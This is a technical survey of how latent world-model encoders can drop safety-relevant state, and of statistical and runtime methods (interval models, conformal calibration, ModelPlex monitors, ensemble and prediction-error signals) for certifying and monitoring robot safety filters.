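Ordinary training can favour encoders like the one that keeps only the pole. Many world models learn by predicting their own next latent state. On its own, this objective favours an encoder that maps every image to the same vector, because that vector is perfectly predictable, so designers add a second term that keeps the latent states spread out. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder drops every unstable direction.

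The proof uses a linear system whose stable variables evolve independently of the unstable ones. An encoder that outputs only the stable variables can predict its next output without error, and rescaling gives the outputs the required spread. The heater has this structure because its setting can be predicted perfectly without knowing the vessel's temperature.

As a remedy, Toso and colleagues also train the network to recover the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a short sequence. In a linear system, an encoder that does this perfectly cannot drop any direction that the actions can influence within the sequence. On a simulated cartpole with camera images, a simple feedback controller designed on the latent model balanced the pole in all ten trials with this added objective and in none of ten without it. Planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least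 nine of ten trials with or without the objective, so the encoders trained without it had not lost the pole's motion entirely.

Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, prove that predicting latent states further ahead does not solve the problem. Reconstructing the full real state from latent predictions many steps ahead does help in linear systems, provided the latent state has enough dimensions. They also tested both training methods on a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections. The controller based on latent prediction let the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds, while the one based on reconstruction brought it back upright.

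These remedies favour features that grow over time or respond to the robot's actions, but safety can depend on a feature that does neither. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested an encoder with the action-recovery term in a maze where a block could lie in different places. The block was visible in the camera images but missing from the latent state. A safety filter using that latent state could not tell apart the two scenes in any of 600 pairs where the block's position alone determined whether an action was safe.

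### Requiring the encoder to keep the cart's position

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues test what happens when training requires an encoder to keep the safety-relevant fact, here the cart's position in a cartpole task. Their encoders compress four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) into two. The plain encoders learn to make the latent state predictable and to reproduce an expert controller's actions. The other variant must also keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent state by a linear function. Both variants train on the same 40 recorded runs, with 30 matched random seeds each.

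The extra requirement cut the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032. The safety function is 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's distance in metres from the centre, so a defect of 0.803 means that the cart's distance from the centre can differ by about 1.6 metres between states with roughly the same latent state. A defect of 0.032 corresponds to about 6 centimetres. But the latent model's average prediction error was higher for the encoders that kept the cart's position (1.29 against 0.96), although the ranges overlapped, so a designer who chose encoders by prediction error might well have picked the worse ones.

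For each encoder, Mootz and colleagues then compared the largest value of the latent barrier with the estimated margin Lγ/α + D̄. If the largest value exceeds the margin, the bound would indicate safety for some latent states. The largest value exceeded the margin for none of the 29 plain encoders and for 29 of the 30 others. The thirtieth plain encoder is missing because its controller ran the cart off the track.

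The designer chooses α, and the count of 29 is for α = 4. With α = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders that kept the cart's position had a usable bound, because the prediction-error term, Lγ/α, is then four times as large. None of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any of the four α values tested. The difference between the variants does not show that one drove more safely, since 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track.

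The encoders are tiny and take the true state as input. Their training also used the true rates of change and an expert that knew the full state. A world model learned from images would have none of these. The defect estimates come from sampled states and can be too high or too low, so even a usable bound based on them is not a certificate. Computing the defect also requires the true state, so Mootz and colleagues replace it with a measure based on labelled data in their later study.

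### What the camera cannot show

No training objective can make an encoder keep a fact that its observations do not contain. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates two versions of this problem on a real robot arm.

An estimation gap occurs when the observations do not reveal whether the system is safe now. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter trained with colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, the filter lifted it every time.

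The other is a prediction gap, in which a failure is obvious once it happens but cannot be predicted from the earlier observations. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model trained on colour images put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

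The wax example violates the label condition for a sound mapping because pans above and below 72°C can share a latent state. The bottle example violates the step condition. Before the arm tilts it, a full bottle and an empty one are both safe, but they lead to different next states, and a model that predicts only "no spill" omits one of them. A sound model based on colour images would have to allow for a spill from every opaque bottle, so a filter that used it would never let the arm pour.

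Kim and colleagues moved some way toward such a filter by making theirs more cautious. They used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of spills. In new trials with a full bottle, the filters with and without touch both let 14% through. But with an empty bottle, the filter that relied on colour images blocked 82% of harmless pours, while the one with touch blocked 40%.

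In the wax experiment, the world model received only colour images but was trained to predict infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at widely varying temperatures. The robot had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not detect when the wax was close to its temperature limit.

A test of accuracy could easily have missed the estimation gap. A simple classifier classified the wax correctly 87% of the time from encoded colour images, compared with 97% from infrared. Most examples were safe, so a classifier could score well while rarely reporting danger. Kim and colleagues instead estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each kind of image removes, and found 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

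### Checking a set of states instead of a point

Even when the encoder receives every relevant quantity, its input may be slightly wrong. A latent safety filter normally encodes the best estimate of the real state and evaluates the barrier at that one point. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead encode every state that the sensor errors allow. For the same reason, "some" is replaced with "every" in the step condition when a tank's reading could match two cells.

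The program pushes a box around the estimated state through the encoder layer by layer. The result is a zonotope, a shape consisting of a centre c plus every combination of vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Where a layer is curved, the program encloses it between straight lines, so the zonotope is an over-approximation. For a linear barrier w·z + b, the lowest value over the zonotope is w·c + b minus the sum of all |w·gⱼ|. The filter uses this value instead of the value at the centre.

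Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that carries a swinging load through a gate. The encoder compresses 16 state variables into 8. The drone passed through safely in all five scenarios with the set-based check, in one with the check at a single point, and in two with a fixed margin added to the point check. In 4.1% of barrier evaluations, the point check passed while the set check failed. In those cases, the uncertainty allowed for a state that was unsafe according to the learned barrier, but the drone was not necessarily in one.

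A fixed margin did worse because the uncertainty affects the barriers very differently. The average gap between the two checks was about 12 times as large for vertical clearance as for the energy of the swinging load, so a single margin was too small for clearance and needlessly large for energy.

The success in simulation does not prove that the real drone is safe. Wu and colleagues found a prediction error of up to 2.46 in 547 recorded steps near the gate, and the worst error over all states could be larger. After they subtract the effect of this error, the margins for all three barriers are negative, so safety in the latent model does not formally guarantee safety in the full simulation.

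The set-based check also addresses a different uncertainty from the fiber defect, as Mootz and colleagues point out. Better sensors shrink the set of states the drone might be in, but the encoder alone determines the fiber. If the encoder dropped the load's swing, states in the box that differ only in swing would get the same latent state, so varying the swing would not reduce the lowest barrier value over the set.

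## Estimating from data whether a learned mapping is sound

Suppose testers record 10,000 independent visits to the cell [4,5), and the tank's next level always lies in [4,5) or [5,6), the two successors the model lists. Then, with 95% confidence, the chance that a visit leads anywhere else is below about 3 in 10,000. A longer record would lower this bound but never bring it to zero, and the step condition allows no unlisted successors.

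If none of n visits leads to an unlisted successor, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability p of an unlisted successor is about 3/n. At that value of p, the probability of seeing no unlisted successor in n visits, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 5%. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial had, because the drug could still cause them.

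### How far a clean record reaches

At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the next 10,000 visits would have a 95% chance of including at least one unlisted transition. To show that the risk is below 1% over a future period, testers need about 300 clean visits for every visit in that period. A tank that visits the cell once per second would need 300 days of clean testing for one day of use. No finite record can show that the risk stays low over an unlimited period, because even a tiny constant risk per step eventually adds up to near certainty.

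Extra knowledge about the system can close this gap. According to *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015), watching runs of a random system is enough to obtain guarantees about a limited number of steps, such as the first 1,000. A guarantee without a time limit requires more information, such as the system's smallest transition probability. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) lists complete knowledge of the system and knowledge of which transitions exist as alternatives to knowing that probability.

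If every possible transition had a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, the chance of missing a given one in 10,000 visits would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. Testers could then leave an unseen transition out of the model with great confidence, however long the system runs. The designers of a computer game may know such a minimum because they programmed the probabilities, but nobody knows it for a tank. If neighbours connect a new inlet once in 20 years, that is about once in 630 million steps at one step per second.

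The rule of three also assumes that the visits are independent and resemble future ones. Ten thousand visits in one dry week share the same weather, so they are weak evidence about whether the mapping is sound in rain.

Real states in the same fiber can behave differently, so the estimate also depends on the mix of real states that the test policy produced in each cell. If every tank in the test entered [4,5) at a level below 4.2, none would move to [5,6), and the testers would put the chance of that move below 3 in 10,000. But a retrained agent that brings the tank to 4.9 would cause the move on every visit.

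### Intervals in place of probabilities

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by assuming that designers know the dynamics and the policy exactly. They then need data only to estimate the errors of the vision network that estimates the state from camera images.

Their program divides real states into tiles and the network's estimates into bins. For each tile, it counts how often each estimate occurs and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability. The interval is valid for samples of any size. For example, if 20 of 200 images from a tile produce a certain estimate, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 15%. The policy and the dynamics then determine which tiles can follow each combination of tile and estimate.

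The result is an interval model, which puts a lower and an upper bound on each estimated probability. Peper and colleagues call such a model statistically sound if it allows for the real system's behaviour with probability at least 1 − α over the random draw of data. A model checker then searches for the worst combination of successors and probabilities within the intervals and returns a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a run meets the specification.

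The algorithm in the paper falls short of this definition in three places:

- It divides α among the possible estimates at one tile, but not among the tiles. For 95% confidence in all 1,008 tiles of their second case study at once, each tile would need about 99.995%.
- It computes intervals only for estimates that occur in the data. By the rule of three, an estimate that never occurs in 200 images can still have a probability of 1.5%.
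- It evaluates the policy and the dynamics only at the corners of each tile. A neural network may choose a different action in the middle.

Each of these can make the model too narrow. In their experiments, the model did cover every real trajectory that Peper and colleagues checked.

Estimating errors tile by tile also helps when the policy changes. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, likewise combine known dynamics with intervals for perception errors to guarantee safety over a finite horizon. They point out that a new policy changes how often the agent visits each state, but not how often the network misreads that state. But a new environment can change the error rates. Fog, for example, could make the network misread states it used to read correctly.

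### The nested guarantee

For the environment that supplied the data, Peper and colleagues state the guarantee as one probability inside another:

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the run meets the specification) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability covers chance events within a run, such as a badly misread image at a critical moment, and the outer one covers chance in the collection of the data. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.31, the method concludes that at least 69% of runs succeed, and conclusions reached this way are correct for at least 95% of possible datasets. If an operator runs a thousand robots, bad luck within runs affects some of them, while a misleading dataset can make the bound wrong for all of them.

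For a new environment, engineers collect fresh images and compute a third number, γ. At each tile, the program starts with a uniform prior, which amounts to one imaginary observation of every possible estimate, and adds the real counts. It then draws many sets of error rates from the resulting posterior. The share of draws that fall inside the old intervals is the tile's value of 1 − γ, the probability that the tile's new error rates fit the old model. If all tiles fit, runs in the new environment also succeed with probability at least 1 − β. This holds whether or not the intervals were right about the old environment, so it doesn't depend on α.

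Unlike α, γ is a degree of belief and depends on the prior. In one example from the paper, a tile has 28 real observations and 11 possible estimates, so the prior's imaginary observations make up more than a quarter of the total.

### Two case studies

In the first case study, a simulated agent has to come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but gets only noisy observations of the waypoint. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. They checked ten starting points with α = 0.05, and the guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the farthest and 84% from the nearest.

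Peper and colleagues then tested whether γ can be used to detect a changed environment, using 1,000 trajectories from each of 14 environments. In the four unchanged environments, every run succeeded and 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In the other ten, position estimates were off by 2.45 to 3 units, success rates ranged from 2.5% to 50%, and 1 − γ was always zero. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the groups were far apart because they left out environments with smaller errors, which they could not classify as inside or outside the model.

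In a separate test, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%, while 1 − γ fell from 0.46 to 0.41.

The second case study is the mountain car, which has to gain momentum to climb a hill. A vision network estimates its position from noisy images. With 100 images per tile, the model checker guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps from two starting states. In one of them, the car is at position 0.2 and moving at its top speed of 0.07 per step. At that speed, the goal at 0.45 is only about four steps away.

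In both studies, the model allowed roughly five times as many transitions as the real system showed. Both specifications also have a time limit, so neither result is an invariance certificate.

### When one bad cell is enough

The values of 1 − γ in these studies are medians over all tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some tiles have so little data that the minimum would be very low even in an unchanged environment. The median detected large changes well, but it does not support a safety guarantee. They state their theorem for new environments only for their most conservative method.

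The original tank has ten cells of width 1 and a camera that reads the level. In a new environment, glare makes the camera read 4.5 whenever the true level is in [5,6). The other nine cells are unaffected, and each has a 1 − γ of 0.95, so the median over all ten is 0.95. But at a level of 5.9 the pump now adds water, and the next level can reach 6.7, so the certified set [4,6) is no longer invariant. The minimum would have revealed the problem, because 1 − γ for [5,6) is close to zero.

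Even the minimum can be too optimistic, because an invariance proof needs every tile in the certified set to fit. If 576 tiles each fit independently with probability 0.99, the probability that they all fit is 0.003. To guarantee a 95% probability that all tiles fit without assuming independence, the average γ would have to be below about 0.00009. That would take far more data per tile or a certified set with far fewer tiles.

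### What other methods assume

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) learn both the dynamics and the state mapping in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*. Their latent states come from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses the real state and then reconstructs it. They divide the latent space into cells.

Reed and colleagues' method takes fibers into account. In their example, the real state is a pair (x, y), whose next values are x + y and 0.1x − y, and the encoder keeps only z = x + y. The next z is 1.1x, which z alone does not determine. If z is 1 and x can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the next z can be anywhere from 0 to 1.1. A model that predicted a single value would violate the step condition, so they learn the range of possible next values, with a bound on the error.

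In return, they assume that the data contain the full real state and that the dynamics are deterministic and don't vary more sharply than a known limit. The encoder must be a convex function with connected fibers. Their stated confidence of at least 99.99% comes from the step that maps the goal and the unsafe regions into the latent space, and it holds only if these assumptions do.

In Reed and colleagues' largest test, a robot steers around obstacles using 24 distance readings. The encoder compresses 26 numbers into two, and the method verified about 48% of the latent space. Near one obstacle, the same latent cell contained a start from which the robot reached the goal and another from which it failed, so a sound method cannot verify that cell. The distance readings also jump at the edges of obstacles, which violates the smoothness assumption for the original system. Reed and colleagues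 argue that their learned model covers these jumps but is more conservative as a result.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, allow random dynamics. A mean embedding represents a probability distribution as a function, roughly the average of small bumps centred on its samples. The distance between two such functions measures how much the distributions differ. For each cell and action, the abstract model includes every distribution over next cells within a distance ε of the estimate. This ε is the sum of the learning error, the variation among states in the same cell, and the error from moving each next state to the centre of its cell. More data reduce the learning error, but the other two terms shrink only with smaller cells.

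A test of the method used a heating system whose temperature must stay between 19 and 22 degrees for 15 steps. The guaranteed probability of success averaged 6% with 35 cells and 71% with 1,000, though the controllers succeeded about 99% of the time in simulation in both cases. Computing the controller took 12 seconds with 35 cells and nearly four hours with 1,000.

The guarantee depends on an assumed limit on the learning error. Gracia and Lahijanian derive an explicit formula for this limit, but with their settings and 7,000 samples, one term of the formula is already about 0.12. Their experiment uses limits between 0.023 and 0.09, so the reported guarantees depend on the assumption rather than the formula.

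In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield, a program that restricts an agent to actions whose worst-case risk stays within a set limit. They also use Clopper–Pearson intervals, but they divide the permitted error among all transitions, so the confidence level applies to the whole model. In their tests, shields based on simple estimates of the probabilities often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce, while the robust shields, which use the intervals, met it. But with too few samples, the intervals were too wide for any robust shield to exist.

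These guarantees have no time limit. To obtain them, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every transition has a known minimum probability. They note that without such an assumption, the intervals always leave a small chance of a transition that has never been observed, no matter how much data is collected. If every safe state had such a chance of leading to an unsafe one, the worst-case risk over unlimited time would be 100%.

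They also take the state mapping as given and assume that each abstract state and action has one true distribution. The tank's cell [4,5) violates this assumption, because the chance of moving up depends on where in the cell the level is. They need a simulator that can start from any abstract state, because they draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. For a physical agent in an open world, someone would have to show that the simulator is sound.

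Designers who know the structure of a system can need less data. Interval models usually treat every transition separately, even when one unknown quantity, such as the power of a pump, affects many of them. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) estimates the shared quantities instead, which gives substantially tighter results. For example, 1,000 clean visits to each of ten cells bound the chance of an unlisted successor at 0.3% per cell. If the chance is the same in every cell, the combined record lowers the bound to 0.03%. But a fault in only one cell, such as the glare between levels 5 and 6, would make the combined bound wrong.

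### Conformal calibration

A latent safety filter usually scores the danger of each proposed action and rejects the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses this threshold from recorded hazards so that the probability of accepting a new hazard is at most a chosen value δ. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set their pouring filter's threshold this way.

Suppose engineers have n recorded hazards that they did not use in training. Let k be δ(n + 1), rounded down, and let the threshold be the k-th smallest of their scores. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The filter accepts it only if its score is among the k smallest, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1) ≤ δ. With 598 hazards and δ = 0.02, k is 11, and the probability is at most 11/599, or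 about 1.8%.

The bound mainly assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the recorded and new hazards carries no information. It doesn't require a sound state mapping, a correct world model or good classifier scores, although a filter built on a poor classifier typically refuses more safe actions.

Scarbro and Mangal point out that a change of policy can break this premise, because the agent then meets different situations. For example, in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues calibrate the filters on random actions, but the planner that the filters supervise chooses its actions deliberately. The paper leaves extending the bound to a planner's actions for future work.

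Conformal calibration also bounds the error for a single decision, not for a whole run. If 16.8% of random actions are hazards, as in the study's data, a filter that accepts 2% of those hazards lets one through about once in 300 proposed actions. A stricter bound on the share of hazards accepted requires more recorded hazards. With 598, the lowest possible bound is 1/599, or about 0.17%, and a bound of one in a million would require 999,999.

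### The overlap of a latent space

A filter can meet any level δ by rejecting every action, so Mootz and colleagues also measure how many safe actions a filter must reject because of the latent state. They group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

If a filter treats all transitions in a cell alike and accepts no recorded unsafe transition, it must refuse every cell that contains one, along with any safe transitions there. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least the overlap, which is the share of recorded safe transitions that lie in cells with at least one unsafe transition. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

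Suppose three cells hold 100, 90 and 20 safe transitions and 0, 10 and 80 unsafe ones, respectively. The filter must refuse the second and third cells, which hold 110 of the 210 safe transitions, so the overlap is 52%.

Unlike the fiber defect, the overlap needs only labelled transitions, but it depends on the size of the cells. If each cell held a single transition, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, including one that drops the most important fact. The overlap can therefore compare encoders at the same resolution, but it cannot show that a mapping is sound. In the maze study described next, a filter that refused every cell with a recorded hazard still accepted between 1.1% and 1.3% of new hazards.

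### The maze study

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in the simulated maze with the block, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The block lies in one of seven places in each episode. The encoders receive the camera images and the ball's position and velocity. An action counts as a hazard if it, or the braking that follows, makes the ball touch the block or a wall.

The planner's own encoder, which dropped the block, learns without safety labels. The jointly trained encoder has the same design but also learns to predict the labels. The separate safety encoder learns from the labels alone, and the planner does not use it. For each encoder, Mootz and colleagues trained a small classifier and calibrated its threshold at δ = 0.02.

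| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 1.8% | 15% |
| Jointly trained | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 2.1% | 3% |

These overlaps are for 100 groups of latent states. With 200 groups, they fall to about 0.85, 0.80 and 0.37. The safety encoder has the lowest overlap at every resolution tested, but the ranking of the other two varies with resolution.

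The calibrated filters refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because they are allowed to accept 2% of hazards and can treat transitions in the same cell differently. Their refusals also depend on the classifier. The same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the full true state and 16% when given the safety encoder's output. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove that an encoder has lost information.

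A more direct test uses the 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position decides whether an action is safe. The filter made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of pairs with the safety encoder, 10% with the jointly trained encoder, and none with the planner's own encoder. Training with safety labels was therefore not enough to make the jointly trained encoder keep information about the block.

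With the planner in control, the ball reached the goal in 72% of episodes where the block left a route open, both with no filter and with the safety encoder's filter. The other two filters reduced this to 39% and 32%. The safety encoder's filter cut wall contacts from 37% to 6% of all episodes and block contacts from 11% to 1%. The other two filters kept wall contacts to 1% or less but often stopped the ball altogether. The study covers one maze and one world model, so the filters may rank differently on other tasks.

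### Meeting the bound while missing one kind of hazard

The filter with the planner's encoder met the 2% level but accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. This can happen because conformal calibration bounds the average acceptance rate over all hazards, and most hazards in the maze involve walls. For example, if 900 of 1,000 hazards involve a wall and 100 involve the block, a filter that accepts 3 of the wall hazards and 15 of the block hazards accepts only 1.8% overall.

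If the block caused a larger share of hazards in use than in the recorded data, the filter would exceed 2% even if its scores stayed the same. Exchangeability would no longer hold, and the overall figure from the old data would not show the increase.

Engineers could calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of hazard, which at δ = 0.02 requires at least 49 recorded hazards of each kind. Separate thresholds would not fix the planner's encoder, however. The filter makes the same decision in both scenes of every pair, so refusing 98% of the hazardous scenes would mean refusing 98% of the matching safe ones.

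The rule of three has the same limitation. If only 100 of the tank's 10,000 clean visits took place during heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain is 3%, not 0.03%. Engineers can compute separate bounds only for conditions they recorded. If nobody knows about the second inlet, nobody will have recorded whether it was open on each visit.

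## Checking the mapping while the agent runs

An agent can detect the second inlet once it opens, even if nobody anticipated it, by comparing each change in the tank's level with the changes the model allows. For example, if the level rises by 0.2 while the pump removes 0.5, the disturbance must be 0.7. The model allows at most 0.3, so the certificate no longer covers this tank.

### Monitors derived from a proof

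*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from the verified model. It starts from the condition that the model has at least one run from the previous measured state to the current one. A theorem prover then works through the model's loops, choices and differential equations in advance, reducing this condition to arithmetic on the measurements. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the result as a proof done mostly offline, with a few measurements supplying the parts that link it to reality.

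For the tank, the question is whether some d from −0.3 to +0.3 satisfies x′ = x + u + d, where u is the pump's +0.5 or −0.5. Eliminating d gives the monitor:

−0.3 ≤ x′ − x − u ≤ 0.3

If the tank started in the certified set and every step so far has passed this test, the induction behind the certificate holds for this run, so the current level is in the certified set. Mitsch and Platzer prove this result in general. It covers the run up to the latest measurement, and claims about the next step still depend on the model.

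A simpler monitor would raise an alarm when the level passes 10, but by then the tank has overflowed. An alarm when the level leaves [4,6) would come earlier, but still later than necessary. Suppose the inlet opens when the level is 5.2 and the ordinary disturbance is zero. The level rises to 5.4 at the next step, which requires a disturbance of 0.7, but it does not leave [4,6) until the fourth step.

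The monitor doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch. If the combined effect of a small leak and some rain stays within ±0.3, it raises no alarm, and none is needed because the proof covers any disturbance in that range. The monitor can also raise an alarm when the tank is in no danger. A disturbance of 0.4 triggers one, even though the set [4,6) stays invariant for disturbances of up to 0.5. An engineer could avoid this by redoing the proof for ±0.5 and deriving the monitor from the new proof.

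Mitsch and Platzer also derive a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the pump or valve, and a prediction monitor, which checks whether a limited deviation from the model could make the system unsafe before the next check. They simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that runs every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor blocked an excessive inflow. From 12 seconds, an unplanned disturbance added 0.05 per second. The controller monitor did not react because the commands were acceptable. At 14 seconds, the model monitor detected that the level did not fit the model. Only about 0.1 extra had flowed in by then, so the backup action kept the tank safe.

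### Noisy readings and slow drift

Sensor errors force a monitor to be more lenient. If each tank reading can be off by 0.1, the change between two readings can be off by 0.2, so the monitor has to accept apparent disturbances from −0.5 to +0.5. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) covers this case. The controller has to be safe for every true value close to the reading, but the monitor can only check whether at least one of those values is consistent with the model.

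A sensor that jams at 4.5 just passes this test. The pump adds 0.5 and the reading stays the same, which implies a disturbance of −0.5. Over two steps, these implied disturbances add up to −1.0, but real disturbances can account for at most −0.6 of that, and reading errors for at most another −0.2, because the middle reading cancels out. A monitor that keeps a history therefore raises an alarm after two steps, when the true level is still at most about 6.1.

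Mitsch and Platzer describe an approaching aircraft that flies at a constant speed of 0.5, which a sensor measures to within 0.1. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings accepts any change of up to 0.2, so the speed can drift for several steps without an alarm. After ten steps, their bound allows a total deviation of 2.2, more than four times the aircraft's speed. Their improved monitor keeps track of the range of true speeds that fit all the readings so far, and it detects the drift earlier. Their safety theorems assume that each sensor's error stays within its stated bound.

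### Three signals for learned world models

A learned world model usually gives a single prediction or a probability distribution rather than a range proven to contain the next state. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that the model is wrong.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state. The networks learn from the same recorded transitions but start with different weights. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The latent safety filter treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid.

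One of their examples shows why they score the whole transition. A world model had never been trained on a car entering a certain forbidden region. When it had to predict this, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead. The predicted latent state looked ordinary, so a check of that state alone would have missed the error.

Seo and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, but they have only familiar transitions to calibrate on. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition by mistake, but not how many unfamiliar transitions it misses.

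In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) check whether the learned safety value is consistent with its own training target. The filter estimates how safe a proposed action is before each step, then recalculates that estimate afterward using the new observation. If the first estimate was too high, the filter becomes stricter about later actions.

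*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next observation. The filter draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on past errors, and uses the lowest safety value it can find in the ball. Of these methods, this one is closest to the tank monitor, because it compares a prediction with what happened. But the encoder also receives the prediction as an input, so the comparison is not fully independent. If the encoder relied heavily on that input, the measured distance could understate the error.

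### The slippery region

Cao and Bansal compared these signals on a simulated car that steers around obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories at normal speed, then added a region where the car moves 1.5 times as fast.

| Signal | What it compares | Response in the slippery region |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Several predictions with one another | Stayed below its threshold until the collision |
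| Value consistency | The safety value with its own training target | Stayed at zero for several steps, and the car collided |
| Latent prediction error | The predicted latent state with the observed one | Rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time |

The ensemble's members had all learned from cars at normal speed, so they predicted the same wrong position. Five tank models trained before anyone connected the second inlet would likewise all predict that a level of 5.9 will fall. The value-consistency signal similarly failed because the safety value and its target both came from the wrong dynamics, so they could match while the car approached the obstacle.

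Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found another weakness of ensembles, which appears when a widely used type of world model predicts many steps ahead. On four simulated control tasks, predicted sequences that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back toward familiar parts of the latent space. Ensemble disagreement then fell even though the predicted robot state no longer matched the actual one. Berger and colleagues caution that their plots of this drift are qualitative evidence.

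### Results with robot arms

In a second simulation by Cao and Bansal, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Under normal conditions, the filter based on prediction error had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods'. Cao and Bansal then doubled or halved the model's 0.1-second time step, or delayed its observations by two or four steps. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the value-consistency filter or a latent safety filter with a fixed threshold.

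The ensemble filter had the fewest failures under these changes, but it often stopped the arm from finishing because its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold and the backup policy took over until the arm stalled. The same kind of signal was too high here, although it had been too low in the slippery region. Disagreement measures how unfamiliar a transition is to the networks, which may not match how wrong the prediction is.

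Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each filter under each of three conditions, 480 runs in all, and counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved.

- Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the fixed filter and the value-consistency filter prevented few failures, while the ensemble and prediction-error filters prevented many.
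- When observations arrived ten steps late (about two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the one based on prediction error.

The late observations still looked familiar, which probably explains why the ensemble responded too weakly. The prediction-error filter took about 40 milliseconds per step and the others took 17 to 18, all within the roughly 67 milliseconds available at the arm's control rate of 15 steps per second. Because the actions came from recordings, these runs could not show whether a policy would finish the task after the filter had intervened.

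### What a bound on the average guarantees

Cao and Bansal set the radius of the ball by adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the radius, whereas fixed conformal calibration would choose it once from recorded data. The radius is a quantile of the past prediction errors. A number αₜ determines which quantile, and a lower αₜ gives a larger radius. With Cao and Bansal's settings, αₜ starts at 0.2, falls by 0.04 after each miss (a step at which the prediction error exceeds the radius), and rises by 0.01 after each step without one.

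One miss therefore cancels four steps without a miss. If αₜ falls to zero, the radius becomes infinite and no miss is possible. If αₜ reaches 1, the radius is so small that every step counts as a miss. Since αₜ cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the share of misses must approach 20%, and over T steps it differs from 20% by at most 17/T. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proves the general bound without any assumption about the data.

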